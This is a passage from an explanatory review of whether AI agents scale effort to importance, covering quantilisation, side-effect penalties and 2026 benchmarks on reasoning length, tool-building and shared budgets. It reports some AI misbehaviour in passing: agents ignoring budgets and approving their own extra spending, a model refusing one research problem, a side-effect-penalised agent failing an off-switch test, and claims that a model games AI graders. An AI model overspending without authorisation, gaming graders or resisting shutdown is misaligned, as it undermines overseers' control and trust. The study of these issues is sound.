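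Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) separates two versions of the idea. The first is a maximiser whose utility has an upper limit, which doesn't help because the broom's score already has an upper limit of 1. The second is an agent that stops when its *expected* utility reaches a target. If each paperclip is worth 1 and the target is 9, it stops once it is 90% sure it has made ten.

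The second version does stop, but its target doesn't determine which of the adequate plans it chooses. If it needs a 95% chance of filling the cauldron, using a few buckets of water and flooding the valley both qualify. Bostrom points out that if the first plan the agent thinks of is the most extreme one, it has no reason to look for another.

Armstrong also argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may turn into a maximiser, since a maximiser for the same utility does at least as well. A commenter gives the example of an agent with a target of 9 paperclips that enters a game beginning with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets 8. If it wins, it can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. A satisficer would accept the 9, so its expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below the target. If the agent first makes itself a maximiser, it would refuse the 9 to get 10, raising its expected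 total to 9.

Other commenters reply that an agent already above its target has no need to change, and that the result depends on how the agent is defined. If its utility stops rising at 9 paperclips, it gains nothing by trying for 10. Armstrong answers that such an agent is a maximiser with bounded utility, so it would still keep recounting its paperclips.

The effort level on Anthropic's models already works partly as a threshold of this kind, since it affects how certain the model must be before it stops. But using the same threshold for both tickets ignores their importance. With the invented response curves and a threshold of 95%, the agent would finish the log message after 100,000 tokens and still be working on the migration at 150,000. It would do the same even if the log message were fifty times as important.

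### Choosing among ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed *quantilisation* as a way to limit extreme plans. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the agent starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the probability that a human would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. If *q* is 0.1, it picks from the best tenth.

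This limits the harm the objective fails to mention. Write *γ*(*a*) for the base probability of action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) for the probability that the quantiliser picks it. The quantiliser squeezes all its choices into a fraction *q* of the base distribution, so no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. If *c*(*a*) is the hidden harm of an action, and is never negative, then

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *γ*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

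Suppose one in 10,000 of the ways people fill cauldrons causes a flood, with a harm of 10. Copying people then has an expected harm of 0.001. The expected harm is at most 0.01 for a quantiliser that picks from the best tenth of those ways, and at most 0.1 for one that picks from the best hundredth. A maximiser has no such limit, because it may choose the flood every time.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. It also raises the main objection, which is that it is unclear where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. MIRI adds that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. An agent that picks from the best tenth of its options at each of three steps can make a harmful sequence up to 1,000 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, and coding agents often take far more than three steps.

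*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks where the stated reward differed from the real aim. In one, a pinball game, an ordinary optimiser trapped the ball between two bumpers and left it bouncing there. The quantilisers did better than the optimisers on all three tasks. They did substantially better than imitation of human play on only one task, with *q* at 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two.

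Unlike a fixed threshold, quantilisation can make an agent's effort follow importance. If the base distribution records how engineers handle tickets, it will contain long checks of irreplaceable records and few week-long checks of a word's spelling. If engineers would check less once told that the database is a disposable copy, the quantiliser would too. Its priorities then come entirely from the engineers. If the base distribution were instead recorded from agents that treat every ticket alike, the quantiliser would also treat them alike.

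### Penalties for side effects

Another approach subtracts something from the agent's reward when it disturbs its surroundings. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure disturbance by what the agent could still achieve afterwards. They call the method attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, and *Qᵢ* is how well the agent could do at goal *i* after taking an action. The agent compares each action *a* with doing nothing (∅):

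adjusted reward = *R*(*a*) − λ × Σ |*Qᵢ*(*a*) − *Qᵢ*(∅)| / Σ *Qᵢ*(∅)

Here *R* is the ordinary reward, and λ (unrelated to the shadow price of a budget) sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the broom has two auxiliary goals, sweeping the floor and dusting the books, and could score 10 on each if it did nothing. After a flood, it could score only 6 and 2. The drops total 12 out of 20, so at the researchers' default λ of 0.67 the penalty is about 0.4. That far outweighs the 0.0009 gained from another bucket. But if the broom measures the water, it could still score 10 on both goals, so there is no penalty and it can go on measuring.

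In small grid worlds, where an agent might push a crate irretrievably into a corner or bump into a person, Turner and colleagues found that even five randomly generated auxiliary goals could be enough to prevent such side effects. The result depends heavily on what the agent compares its actions with. If it compares the world with how it would have been had it never acted, it may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and then dispose of the vase to cancel the penalty. Comparing each step with doing nothing for that step removes this incentive, but can miss delayed effects. The version that looked only one step ahead failed a test that required it to leave its off-switch alone.

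The penalty can also be so strong that the agent never finishes. In these grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could achieve nothing on any auxiliary goal afterwards. Finishing therefore brought a penalty of exactly λ and a reward of 1, so the agent never reached the goal when λ was above 1.

The method captures one part of importance, since losing the customer records would make many later tasks impossible, while a typo would hardly affect any. But it measures what the *agent* could still do, so the agent might guard a server that nobody needs as carefully as one the company relies on. The setting λ doesn't correct for this. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how wrong the reward may be, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that it is fixed for a given implementation.

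### A price on effort, and the worth it needs

The most direct remedy for endless checking is an explicit penalty on effort. The agent stops when the benefit of the next check is smaller than the penalty for doing it, which is the rule behind the value of computation. The penalty must cover every resource the agent uses. For example, a broom penalised only for thinking can still pour water without penalty.

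A price on effort, like a length penalty, does not match effort to importance unless the agent also knows what each task is worth. An agent that values every task at $100 would skip the second check on the $1,000 migration, even though that check was worth $0.40 more than it cost. A hard token limit does not match effort to importance either, nor does a visible budget counter, which works only if the agent notices it.

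*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, makes a related criticism of agents that optimise less strongly. It predicts that the method would reduce performance too much because it "uniformly restricts the agent's planning and execution capabilities". An agent restricted this way would take less care over the migration as well as the typo.

So these limits mostly cap effort or its side effects. When they do make an agent take more care over more important things, the information about importance comes from elsewhere, such as the engineers' habits or the dollar value of a migration.

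Zhang and colleagues give their agents both a reason to stop and a ranking of what to do next. To prevent endless cleaning, their evaluator gives less credit each time an agent repeats a similar action, but full credit for cleaning a different surface that is dirty. Diminishing credit alone wouldn't stop an agent whose only goal was clean tables, because each extra wipe would still add a little to its score. But their agents have seven values, including achievement, bodily wellness and care for the home, each with its own weight. An agent's total score is the weighted sum of its gains on all seven, so once the table is clean, eating or reading a book scores higher than wiping it again. The weights come from a persona the researchers assign to the agent, and changing the persona changes what the agent does next.

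## Whether language models put more effort into what matters more

The household agents that moved on from a clean table did so because researchers had given them a set of weighted values. Coding agents rarely get such a set, but they may have absorbed some idea of what matters from human writing. To look for signs of this, He et al. took real coding tasks, rated how much harm a failure at each would do, and counted the reasoning tokens that five models used on them.

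### Rating the harm

The tasks were the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was given the correct patches and put 60 of the tasks in the lowest of the three consequence classes, 196 in the middle and 44 in the highest.

One small model's opinion is an unreliable measure of harm, so the researchers compared it with human judgements. Three people, one of whom co-wrote the paper, labelled 75 of the tasks without seeing the patches. The model's agreement with their majority view was 0.50, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

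What the software's maintainers did gives a more independent check. Maintainers often backport a fix that matters enough, meaning they copy it into older versions of the program that people still use. They had backported 8% of the fixes in the lowest class, 21% in the middle and 42% in the highest. Part of this gap arises because some projects backport far more than others, but the order of the three classes stayed the same among projects that backport at all.

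In other records of the maintainers' work, however, fixes in the highest class waited a median of 1.6 days for acceptance, against 2.0 days in the lowest class, and drew about as many comments. Neither difference was statistically significant. By these rough measures, people didn't visibly put more effort into the fixes that mattered most, although waiting times and comments don't measure the time spent thinking.

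### How long the models thought

The table gives the rank correlation between a task's consequence class and the length of each model's reasoning. The correlation would be 1 if a model always reasoned longer about more serious tasks, and 0 if there were no relationship.

| Model | Tasks | Limit on tokens | Correlation with consequence | Extra reasoning on the highest class, compared with the lowest |
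|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 300 | 4,096 | +0.002 | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 171 | 16,000 | +0.203 | 20.5% |
| o4-mini | 171 | 12,000 | +0.239 | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 300 | 8,192 | none given; 99% of tasks hit the limit | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 171 | 24,000 | none given; 54% of tasks hit the limit | – |

The length of Qwen3-8B's reasoning varied from task to task, but not with how consequential the task was. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini, the correlations between reasoning length and consequence are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are weak. Consequence accounts for only about 4% to 6% of the variation in the tasks' ranking by reasoning length.

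The right amount of extra reasoning is hard to determine because it depends on the response curves. If each doubling of effort brings the same improvement, the best effort is proportional to importance, so 31% more reasoning would be right for a failure that did 31% more harm. Most companies would consider corrupted customer data more than 31% worse than a confusing log message.

Even the weak correlations may have little to do with importance. Reports of serious faults might be longer or involve more code, and so take longer to think through. Difficulty is a less likely explanation, because how consequential a task was had almost no relation to how many systems had failed it.

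The last two rows are weaker evidence of failure than they look. He and colleagues treat hitting the limit as one way a model fails to match its effort to consequence. But if DeepSeek-R1 would have used 60,000 tokens on a faulty migration and 25,000 on a typo, a limit of 24,000 would make the two look identical. Among the tasks that DeepSeek-R1 finished before the limit, the relationship between effort and consequence was weak and could have been chance.

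### The same models can recognise what matters

A model can respond to a task's importance only if the task reveals it, and the problem reports do. Given little besides these reports, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 88.6% of the highest-class tasks and put none of them in the lowest class. However, 45 of the 84 tasks it placed in the highest class belonged in the middle one. On a separate set of 140 database tasks, it found 45 of the 47 most serious.

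Claude Sonnet 4.5, given the same limited information, put only 23 of the 44 tasks in the highest class and the other 21 in the middle. So the 88.6% figure depends partly on where a particular model sets the boundary between "serious" and "moderate". Both models easily separated the most serious tasks from the trivial ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the most useful case here because He and colleagues measured both how it labelled the importance of tasks and how long it reasoned about them. It could tell the most serious tasks from the trivial ones, but it reasoned only about a fifth longer about the serious ones. It appears to represent importance fairly well but use it very little. Software outside the model can still act on such labels, and He and colleagues went on to use them in this way to direct effort.

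### What reasoning length leaves out

This audit shows that the models made little use of importance, but it can't establish that they are value-blind. Nobody told the models that anything depended on the tasks, so each model would have had to work out the stakes and then decide to act on them. Each task also ran alone, with its own token limit, so even an agent that judged the importance of every task perfectly would have had no reason to use fewer tokens on fixing a typo.

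Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 more tokens for reasoning also didn't consistently improve its results. If thinking longer doesn't improve a patch, an agent that cares about the outcome shouldn't think longer. It might instead make several attempts, which did raise success in these experiments, but the audit measured only reasoning.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, found some evidence that the length of a model's reasoning reflects something about the task. They gave two open models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, six kinds of problem that people had also solved, including arithmetic, syllogisms and judgements about causes. The models reasoned at greater length on the kinds of problem that took people longer, with a correlation of about 0.89. Within arithmetic, they used more tokens on the harder version of a problem, such as adding three numbers instead of two,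 in 47 of 48 comparisons.

Reasoning length can therefore follow difficulty quite closely, even though it is only weakly related to how much a task matters. Hu and Wang also found that raising the effort setting from low to high barely changed the length of reasoning on arithmetic. They suggest that the setting acts as an upper limit, while training determines how a model spreads its reasoning over different problems. If they are right, and if that training rewarded every correct answer equally, nothing in it would have taught the models to think longer about a serious task than about an equally difficult trivial one.

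All five models in the audit are from 2025, and their successors are far more capable. The audit is good evidence that those models didn't, unprompted, match how much they reasoned about a task to its importance. A weight-swap test on current models, with the stakes stated and a budget shared between the tasks, would be much better evidence of whether language models put more effort into what matters more.

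### Deciding which tools are worth building

Two earlier experiments changed what success was worth while keeping the work the same. When success would benefit a cause the models preferred, they wrote no better essays and answered reading questions barely more accurately. *ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tested a decision closer to an agent's ordinary work, namely whether a reusable tool is worth building.

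In their benchmark, an agent faces 60 mathematical problems one after another, each belonging to one of eight types. The agent can build at most three tools. A tool earns a point for the problem it is built for and for every later problem of the same type. Three of the types appear about 17 times each, and the other five about twice each. The agent knows there are eight types but not which are common.

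Every point is worth the same, so no problem matters more than another in itself. But a tool for a common type of problem is worth several times as much as a tool for a rare one, and the agent has to work this out from what it has seen so far. This is the same kind of derived importance that a planner gives to its subtasks.

An agent that builds a tool the first time a type appears may use one of its three tools on a rare type. Waiting for a second appearance loses one point but gives the agent better evidence that the type is common. On sequences like those in the benchmark, an agent that waits scores 43.0 points on average, compared with 34.6 for one that builds immediately.

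Wang and Xu presented the same 24 sequences in four ways. In the most abstract version, the agent draws coloured balls and decides which colours to keep. In the second, it sees the mathematical problems and claims a type by what is effectively a button press. In the third, it must write code to claim a type, but the score doesn't depend on whether the code works. In the last, it must write a working script and run it on later problems. The table gives the share of each model's choices made at first sight.

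| Model | Coloured balls | Problems, no code | Code required | Working script required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

In the task with coloured balls, Claude Opus 4.8 said that it was still gathering information and that it was too early to commit. When it had to write scripts, it started on one for the first problem and mentioned the budget only when the budget was almost gone. GPT-5.4-mini wrote no script for 13 of the 24 sequences, so its 88% is based on few choices.

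OpenAI's models ran with reasoning off, because the interface Wang and Xu used didn't allow reasoning and tools together. Reasoning was off in every version, so its absence can't explain why the same model waited in one version and not in another. The models might do better at writing scripts with reasoning on.

Building at first sight is more reasonable than it looks from these results, because the benchmark guarantees that a rare type appears among the first three problems and the agent doesn't know this. Wang and Xu calculate that for an agent that considers all possible mixtures of types equally likely, waiting would bring 37.0 points and building at once 36.7. So an agent that knew only its instructions had almost nothing to gain by waiting. The puzzle is why the models waited for balls but not for scripts, when the two decisions had the same structure.

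### Raising the price of a tool

One possible explanation is that the penalty for building a tool at once was too small to be worth avoiding. Wang and Xu tested this, on Claude Haiku 4.5 only, by deducting points for each tool while leaving the sequence of problems unchanged. At 10 points per tool, a tool is still worth building for a common problem type but not for a rare one. At 24 points, almost no tool is worth building. The results below are for an agent allowed three tools, and "at first sight" means how often it built a tool for a new type when it had the chance.

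| Price of a tool | Best possible score | Score with balls | Took new colours at first sight | Score with code | Took new types at first sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.7 | 37.5 | 23% | 32.7 | 97% |
| 10 | 19.7 | 10.1 | 5% | 2.9 | 100% |
| 24 | 0.1 | −33.4 | 6% | −38.5 | 99% |

(The best possible score belongs to someone who knows the whole sequence in advance.)

As the price rose and the tasks stayed the same, the model became much more patient when choosing balls, but the price made no visible difference when it had to write code. This is a fairly clean case of an agent responding to what something is worth in one setting and ignoring it in another.

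Wang and Xu describe the models as near-optimal in the abstract version, but this overstates Haiku's performance at the highest price. An agent that refused every purchase would have scored zero. Haiku lost 33.4 points, which means it still bought nearly all the tools it was allowed. The price affected when it bought tools much more than whether it bought them. Its abstract policy scored only about five points better than its coding policy.

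The researchers also trained a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, to make better choices with coloured balls. The share of choices it made at first sight fell from 74% to 6%, and the improvement carried over when they replaced the balls with coins in a treasure chest or arrows in a quiver. It did not carry over to mathematical problems. Even in the version without code, the model earned 35% of the best possible score after training, compared with 49% before.

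Wang and Xu suspect the cause is how companies train models to write code. The models typically get one unrelated problem after another and are rewarded for each separately, so a tool built for one problem is never useful later. A model trained this way would learn to deal with the current problem. Wang and Xu didn't test this explanation, but it fits a premise of the argument for value-blindness, that each task runs alone.

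### Choosing experiments

In the examples so far, a test suite or a points system defines success. Research is harder to score because a researcher also has to decide which experiments to run and which questions are worth answering. Two benchmarks from 2026 test these decisions, with very different results.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments once someone has set the goal. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting data to train a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test proposes an experiment, a second model writes and runs the code, and the first model studies the result before proposing the next. The whole project is limited to 40 hours on a single graphics processor, so time used for one experiment is unavailable for others.

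Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with 24 human experts who worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and used the best expert attempt on each. They express a model's skill as the computing time the best expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needs. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the ratio is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. It worked on seven of the eight problems and refused the other.

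The margin is wide because the ratios varied enormously between problems. Even so, choosing experiments well means judging what each one is likely to contribute, and the model did this more efficiently than the best of the experts. It also cost less, averaging $282 per attempt against $9,123 for a human expert, including salary.

Claude Opus 5.0 used its computing time more efficiently when higher effort settings made it think more. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried requiring it to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. It then began to write down predictions before seeing the results and to list conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by a further 38%, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

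The models were worse than the experts at deciding which results mattered. In the best human attempts, the experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. An agent that can't tell real improvements from noise will sometimes spend its next ten hours on the wrong idea, even if it chose its first experiment well.

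### Choosing research proposals

Picking a problem worth solving is part of what researchers mean by good taste, but TasteVal doesn't measure it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to measuring it. For that paper, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has yet designed a test for. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

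For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both scores. The models had to say which proposal that researcher preferred. Other researchers' scores agreed with the preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time, followed by Kimi K3 at 59%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last at 41%.

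With so few pairs, each of these figures is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Only Fable 5 beat guessing by more than this margin, and only narrowly. It needed to think for a long time to do so, and scored 48% at its lowest effort setting.

The human figure of 77% also needs some care. Before their discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. The 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because at least one researcher found the choice clear, and the models had no discussion stage. Four proposals also appear in ten pairs each. On the 52 pairs without those proposals, the gap is narrower, with Fable 5 at 62% and the researchers at about 70%.

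About a fifth of the researchers' disagreements came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. Slightly more came from different expectations about what would work in practice, and 17% came from someone misreading the proposal. A model that fails to match an expert's choice may therefore differ from the expert on what matters or on what to expect from the experiment, and the benchmark can't separate the two.

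### Whether models rank means better than goals

TasteVal tests how well a model finds the best way to reach a given goal, while TASTE tests how well it judges which project is better overall. Models may have become good at ranking the means to a given goal but still be poor at ranking goals. The results of Claude Opus 5, which took both tests, are consistent with this. On four of the TasteVal problems, it was about as efficient as the best experts, with a ratio of 1.12. On the TASTE proposals, it scored 51% when asked to predict a researcher's choice and 62% when asked for its own.

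There is similar evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, where Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents the job of reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception and flattery. The people running the study had already decided that these failures were worth reducing, and existing benchmarks could already measure them. The agents' best methods reduced all ten significantly.

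The blogger thezvi makes a version of this claim in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writing that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted, and is very good at producing what an AI grader will score highly. This is one experienced user's impression, unsupported by measurements.

TasteVal and TASTE also differ in feedback. In TasteVal, the model sees a score after each experiment and can correct a bad choice, whereas in TASTE it makes one judgement and never finds out how the project would have gone. To see how much the feedback mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the TasteVal problems. Opus 5's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, neither fall is statistically reliable, and the experts had worked with the score visible. Still,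 much of the models' success in TasteVal may come from being able to check their choices.

The two benchmarks also differ in how directly they measure success. One measures whether a trained model improves on a test. Nobody knows which of the safety proposals would have done the most good, so TASTE measures agreement with experts, who had trouble agreeing among themselves.

Pairs of proposals allow a more direct test. Choosing between two proposals that address the same question mostly requires comparing their methods, while choosing between proposals that address different questions also requires judging which question matters more. If models were better at comparing methods than at judging importance, they should choose better when both proposals address the same question.

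Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions. If this figure comes from the same runs as Fable 5's overall score of 60%, the model was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that answered the same question.

This seems to be because the models gave too much weight to the question. Both the human researchers and the models had instructions not to dwell on how well a proposal answered it. Yet when both proposals answered the same question, fit with the question was the main reason in 42% of the models' explanations, compared with 5% when the questions differed. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from those 18 pairs, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points.

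Eighteen pairs are too few to settle much, but they suggest a narrower claim than the original one. The models seem to have ranked proposals by their immediate goal, even when the instructions asked for a broader judgement of what was worth doing. An agent with this habit might do excellent work on a task while giving little attention to whether the task is worth the effort.

Models don't reliably rank even the means to a stated goal. In Wang and Xu's experiment, the agents choosing tools knew exactly how to score points but still chose badly once they had to write code. Writing code can't be the whole explanation, though, because Claude Opus 4.8, which took part in that experiment, did about equally well in TasteVal whether it wrote its own code (a ratio of 0.80) or left that to another agent (0.84).

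In TasteVal, the agent can easily see that every experiment serves a single project, whereas the problems in the tool-building benchmark arrive one by one, like the unrelated exercises in a coding model's training. If Wang and Xu are right about the effect of that training, a model might weigh options well when they are part of one job but not when the same options arrive as separate jobs.

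## How language models divide one budget among several tasks

If training on separate exercises teaches a model to treat each job as its only one, the weakness should be easiest to see when several jobs share a budget. The main experiments on this, all from 2026, test whether a model notices opportunity cost. An agent can't deliberately favour the migration over the typo unless it recognises that tokens spent on one are lost to the other. But it can recognise this and still ignore importance, as the pass-maximising agent does even though it divides its budget perfectly. The experiments can't show whether a model works harder on what matters more, because they give every task the same number of points.

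### Six problems and one budget

The most thorough test is R³-Bench, by Wang and colleagues. A model receives six problems at once and earns one point for each correct answer. All six come from the same subject, which is Olympiad mathematics, competitive programming or abstract puzzles. Three are easy, two are medium and one is hard, and they appear in random order without labels. The model is told that the problems share one budget, that it may skip some, and that it should aim for the highest total.

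To set the budget, the researchers measured how much each model used when it worked without a limit, then allowed it either 20% or 80% of that amount. In one setting, the model wrote a single response and the budget was in tokens. In the other, it was an agent with a command line, and the budget covered only commands that compute something, such as running a program. Reasoning and saving an answer did not count towards the budget.

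The researchers also ran each model on each problem separately, five times at each of five budget levels, which gave a rough response curve. A program then checked all 46,656 ways of assigning one of these levels, or nothing, to each of the six problems, and found the assignment within the budget with the most expected correct answers. Wang and colleagues call this assignment the oracle. It counts only problems that the model solved in the separate runs, so problems beyond the model's ability don't widen the gap between the oracle's score and the model's own.

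The table shows averages across the three subjects. In each cell, the first number is how many of the six problems the model solved, and the second is the oracle's score.

| Model | No tools, 20% budget | No tools, 80% budget | Tools, 20% budget | Tools, 80% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.0 / 3.7 | 3.3 / 4.8 | 3.8 / 5.1 | 4.2 / 5.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.6 / 3.6 | 3.9 / 5.0 | 4.0 / 4.4 | 4.8 / 5.3 |
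| GLM-5.2 | 1.4 / 2.8 | 2.0 / 3.3 | 3.4 / 4.3 | 4.1 / 5.1 |
| Hy-3 | 1.7 / 2.9 | 3.3 / 4.2 | 1.3 / 3.2 | 1.2 / 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.6 / 1.5 | 2.2 / 2.9 | 2.5 / 4.0 | 4.6 / 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 / 3.1 | 3.1 / 4.2 | 3.5 / 4.0 | 4.8 / 5.1 |

When the subjects are counted separately, the oracle scored higher in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other, where Claude Opus 4.8 could run only one command for all six mathematics problems and so had almost nothing to divide. Without tools, the models solved an average of 1.16 fewer problems than the oracle.

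Some of this gap is unavoidable. A model reading six unfamiliar problems can't determine in advance which ones it will solve using little of the budget, whereas the oracle has the results of the solo runs. The oracle also benefits from luck, because it picks the best of thousands of divisions using success rates from only five runs each.

The differences between models are harder to dismiss. With tools and the larger budget, Claude Opus 4.8 solved about a third of a problem fewer than the oracle. Tencent's Hy-3 solved 1.2 problems to the oracle's 4.0, and it did no better with the larger budget than the smaller.

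The longer prompt doesn't seem to be the cause. Wang and colleagues showed two of the models all six problems but asked them to solve only one, with a generous budget. On average, the models scored about one percentage point lower than when they saw that problem alone.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ran with extended reasoning switched off. The budgets depended on each model's normal use, so some were tiny, and in one condition GPT-5.5 had 36 tokens for six puzzles. Newer models have since replaced both and may divide a budget better.

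### Compared with an even split

Wang and colleagues also estimated how each model would have done if every problem had received a sixth of the budget. Without tools and with the 80% budget, this even split beat the model's own division for about half the models. The abstract gives the number as three out of six, but the results section lists four: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8.

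Whichever count is right, the method favours the even split. It treats a problem as solved if any of the 25 solo runs solved it within a sixth of the budget. The even split therefore gets a full point for a problem that the model solves within that limit in only one of 25 runs, although in a real contest it would usually get nothing for that problem. The result is a reason to doubt the models' own divisions, but it doesn't show that an even split would have beaten them in practice.

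An even split of the 20% budget could leave too few tokens for each puzzle. For GPT-5.5, it came to six tokens per puzzle, fewer than most answers need. This problem arises whenever tasks need a minimum amount of effort and an equal share falls below it.

### Effort that follows the list and the latest error

A problem's place in the list affected how well the models did on it. Without tools, all six models were less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first, at both budgets. The order was random and every problem was worth one point, so the first problem didn't deserve more effort than the others. Yet with the 20% budget, the models used between 20.5% and 52.9% of their output on it, while an equal share would have been 16.7%. They were more likely to reach the token limit on later problems.

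With the 80% budget, the first problem took 16.9% to 23.5%, much closer to an equal share of one sixth. The models may still have spread their effort unevenly over the problems. Because the order was random, a model that gave hard problems ten times as much as easy ones would also have averaged a sixth in each position.

Working through a list in order is sensible when the budget will cover all of it. A model writing a single response has no running count of its tokens, but the agents with tools saw how many commands they had left and also used them poorly.

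In one of these runs, the model DeepSeek-Chat had ten commands for six programming problems. It noted the limit, said it would start with Problem C, and never moved on to another problem. It used the first five commands to write and rewrite the program, and the next three to repair the file and fix compilation errors. The ninth produced a version that compiled, and the tenth ran a sample test. The program was wrong and the agent had not attempted the other five problems, so it scored 0. Working alone, the same model had solved each of four other problems with two commands, so eight commands could have earned four points.

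Starting with Problem C was reasonable, because it was one of the easy problems and the model had once solved it alone with three commands. Each repair was also a reasonable response to the error before it. But the agent never checked whether another problem had become a better use of the next command.

Ten annotators read the runs and assigned a main cause to each problem that the oracle would have funded but the agent missed. With the 20% budget, four of the six agents missed problems most often because they had spent the budget on others. This accounted for 42% of GLM-5.2's misses, 59% of Claude Opus 4.8's, 66% of GPT-5.5's and 95% of Hy-3's. Qwen3.7-Max most often missed problems because it reached them too late.

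With the 80% budget, four agents missed problems most often because they stopped after partial progress. They opened a problem that they had solved when working alone, then left it without submitting an answer. This accounted for 67% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's misses and 55% of GPT-5.5's. Only one annotator labelled each run, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The annotators also recorded whether an agent changed its plan in response to something it had just learned. Four agents did so in 38.5% to 63.4% of their runs. By the annotators' strict definition, GPT-5.5 and Hy-3 never did.

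An agent might stay with a failing task because it expects to finish soon. *BAGEN* tested this expectation in five models on four kinds of task: box-pushing puzzles, search questions, SWE-bench problems and a simulated warehouse. The researchers let each model work without a budget limit, then replayed the run to it. At each step, they asked the model to estimate how much more it would need or to declare the task impossible.

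In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated how much more of the budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and mostly recognised the failure only in the last fifth. An agent that expects its next repair to be the last is likely to see switching to another problem as wasteful. However, the models had only one task at a time, so the results can't establish that optimism causes agents to divide a budget poorly among tasks.

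### Budgets that agents see but barely use

Showing an agent how much of its budget remains may not be enough to change its behaviour. Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* describes experiments in which GPT-5.4 worked on SWE-bench problems, starting with 50,000 tokens for each. The prompt included a live count of the remaining tokens and a warning that the agent would fail the task if it ran out. Ramp sells spending controls to businesses and concludes that agents need external ones, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

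The agents, which came from several families of models, never mentioned the budget in more than 14,000 messages. Their spending and success rates hardly changed, even when Ramp introduced a score that fell with every token. Ramp also gave the agent a tool for requesting more budget, but the agent never used it in over 5,000 turns.

Ramp then made the agent choose whether to continue or stop when it reached the limit. The agent approved its own extra spending 97% of the time when continuing was the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented the two choices neutrally.

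The high approval rates make sense if the agents cared only about passing. Each agent had a single task, stopping meant giving up on it, and no other task could use the tokens it saved, so such an agent should approve every time. The drop to 79% is harder to justify, because the new wording changed the agents' decisions without changing what they stood to gain or lose.

*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives agents choices with clearer trade-offs. Each of its 304 tasks has a budget and a price list. A local keyword search costs 18 units, a web search 70, a "deep research" tool 260 and a call to a human 520. Some questions need only a cheap search while others need deep research, so the agent has to judge whether an expensive action is worth buying. The tasks don't compete with each other, because each has its own budget.

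Under this price list, GPT-5.4 answered correctly within budget on 3.9% of tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17.4% and a Claude Sonnet model on 24.0%. A simple program that always bought the expensive option reached 76.3%, although it had access to the right answers once it made the purchase. On the group of tasks that mostly rewarded saving, it succeeded only 12% of the time.

The most useful results come from changing the budget while keeping the questions fixed. On 115 questions that required deep research, the full route to the answer took about 322 units of budget. GPT-5.4 never used deep research with a budget of 202 units, which was too small for the full route. It used it once with 370 units and three times with 644. In most of these runs it used no tools, so the problem was more that it didn't look for evidence than that it misjudged how much budget deep research would take.

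On 72 questions that a cheap search could answer, all three models spent more when they had more to spend:

| Budget | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
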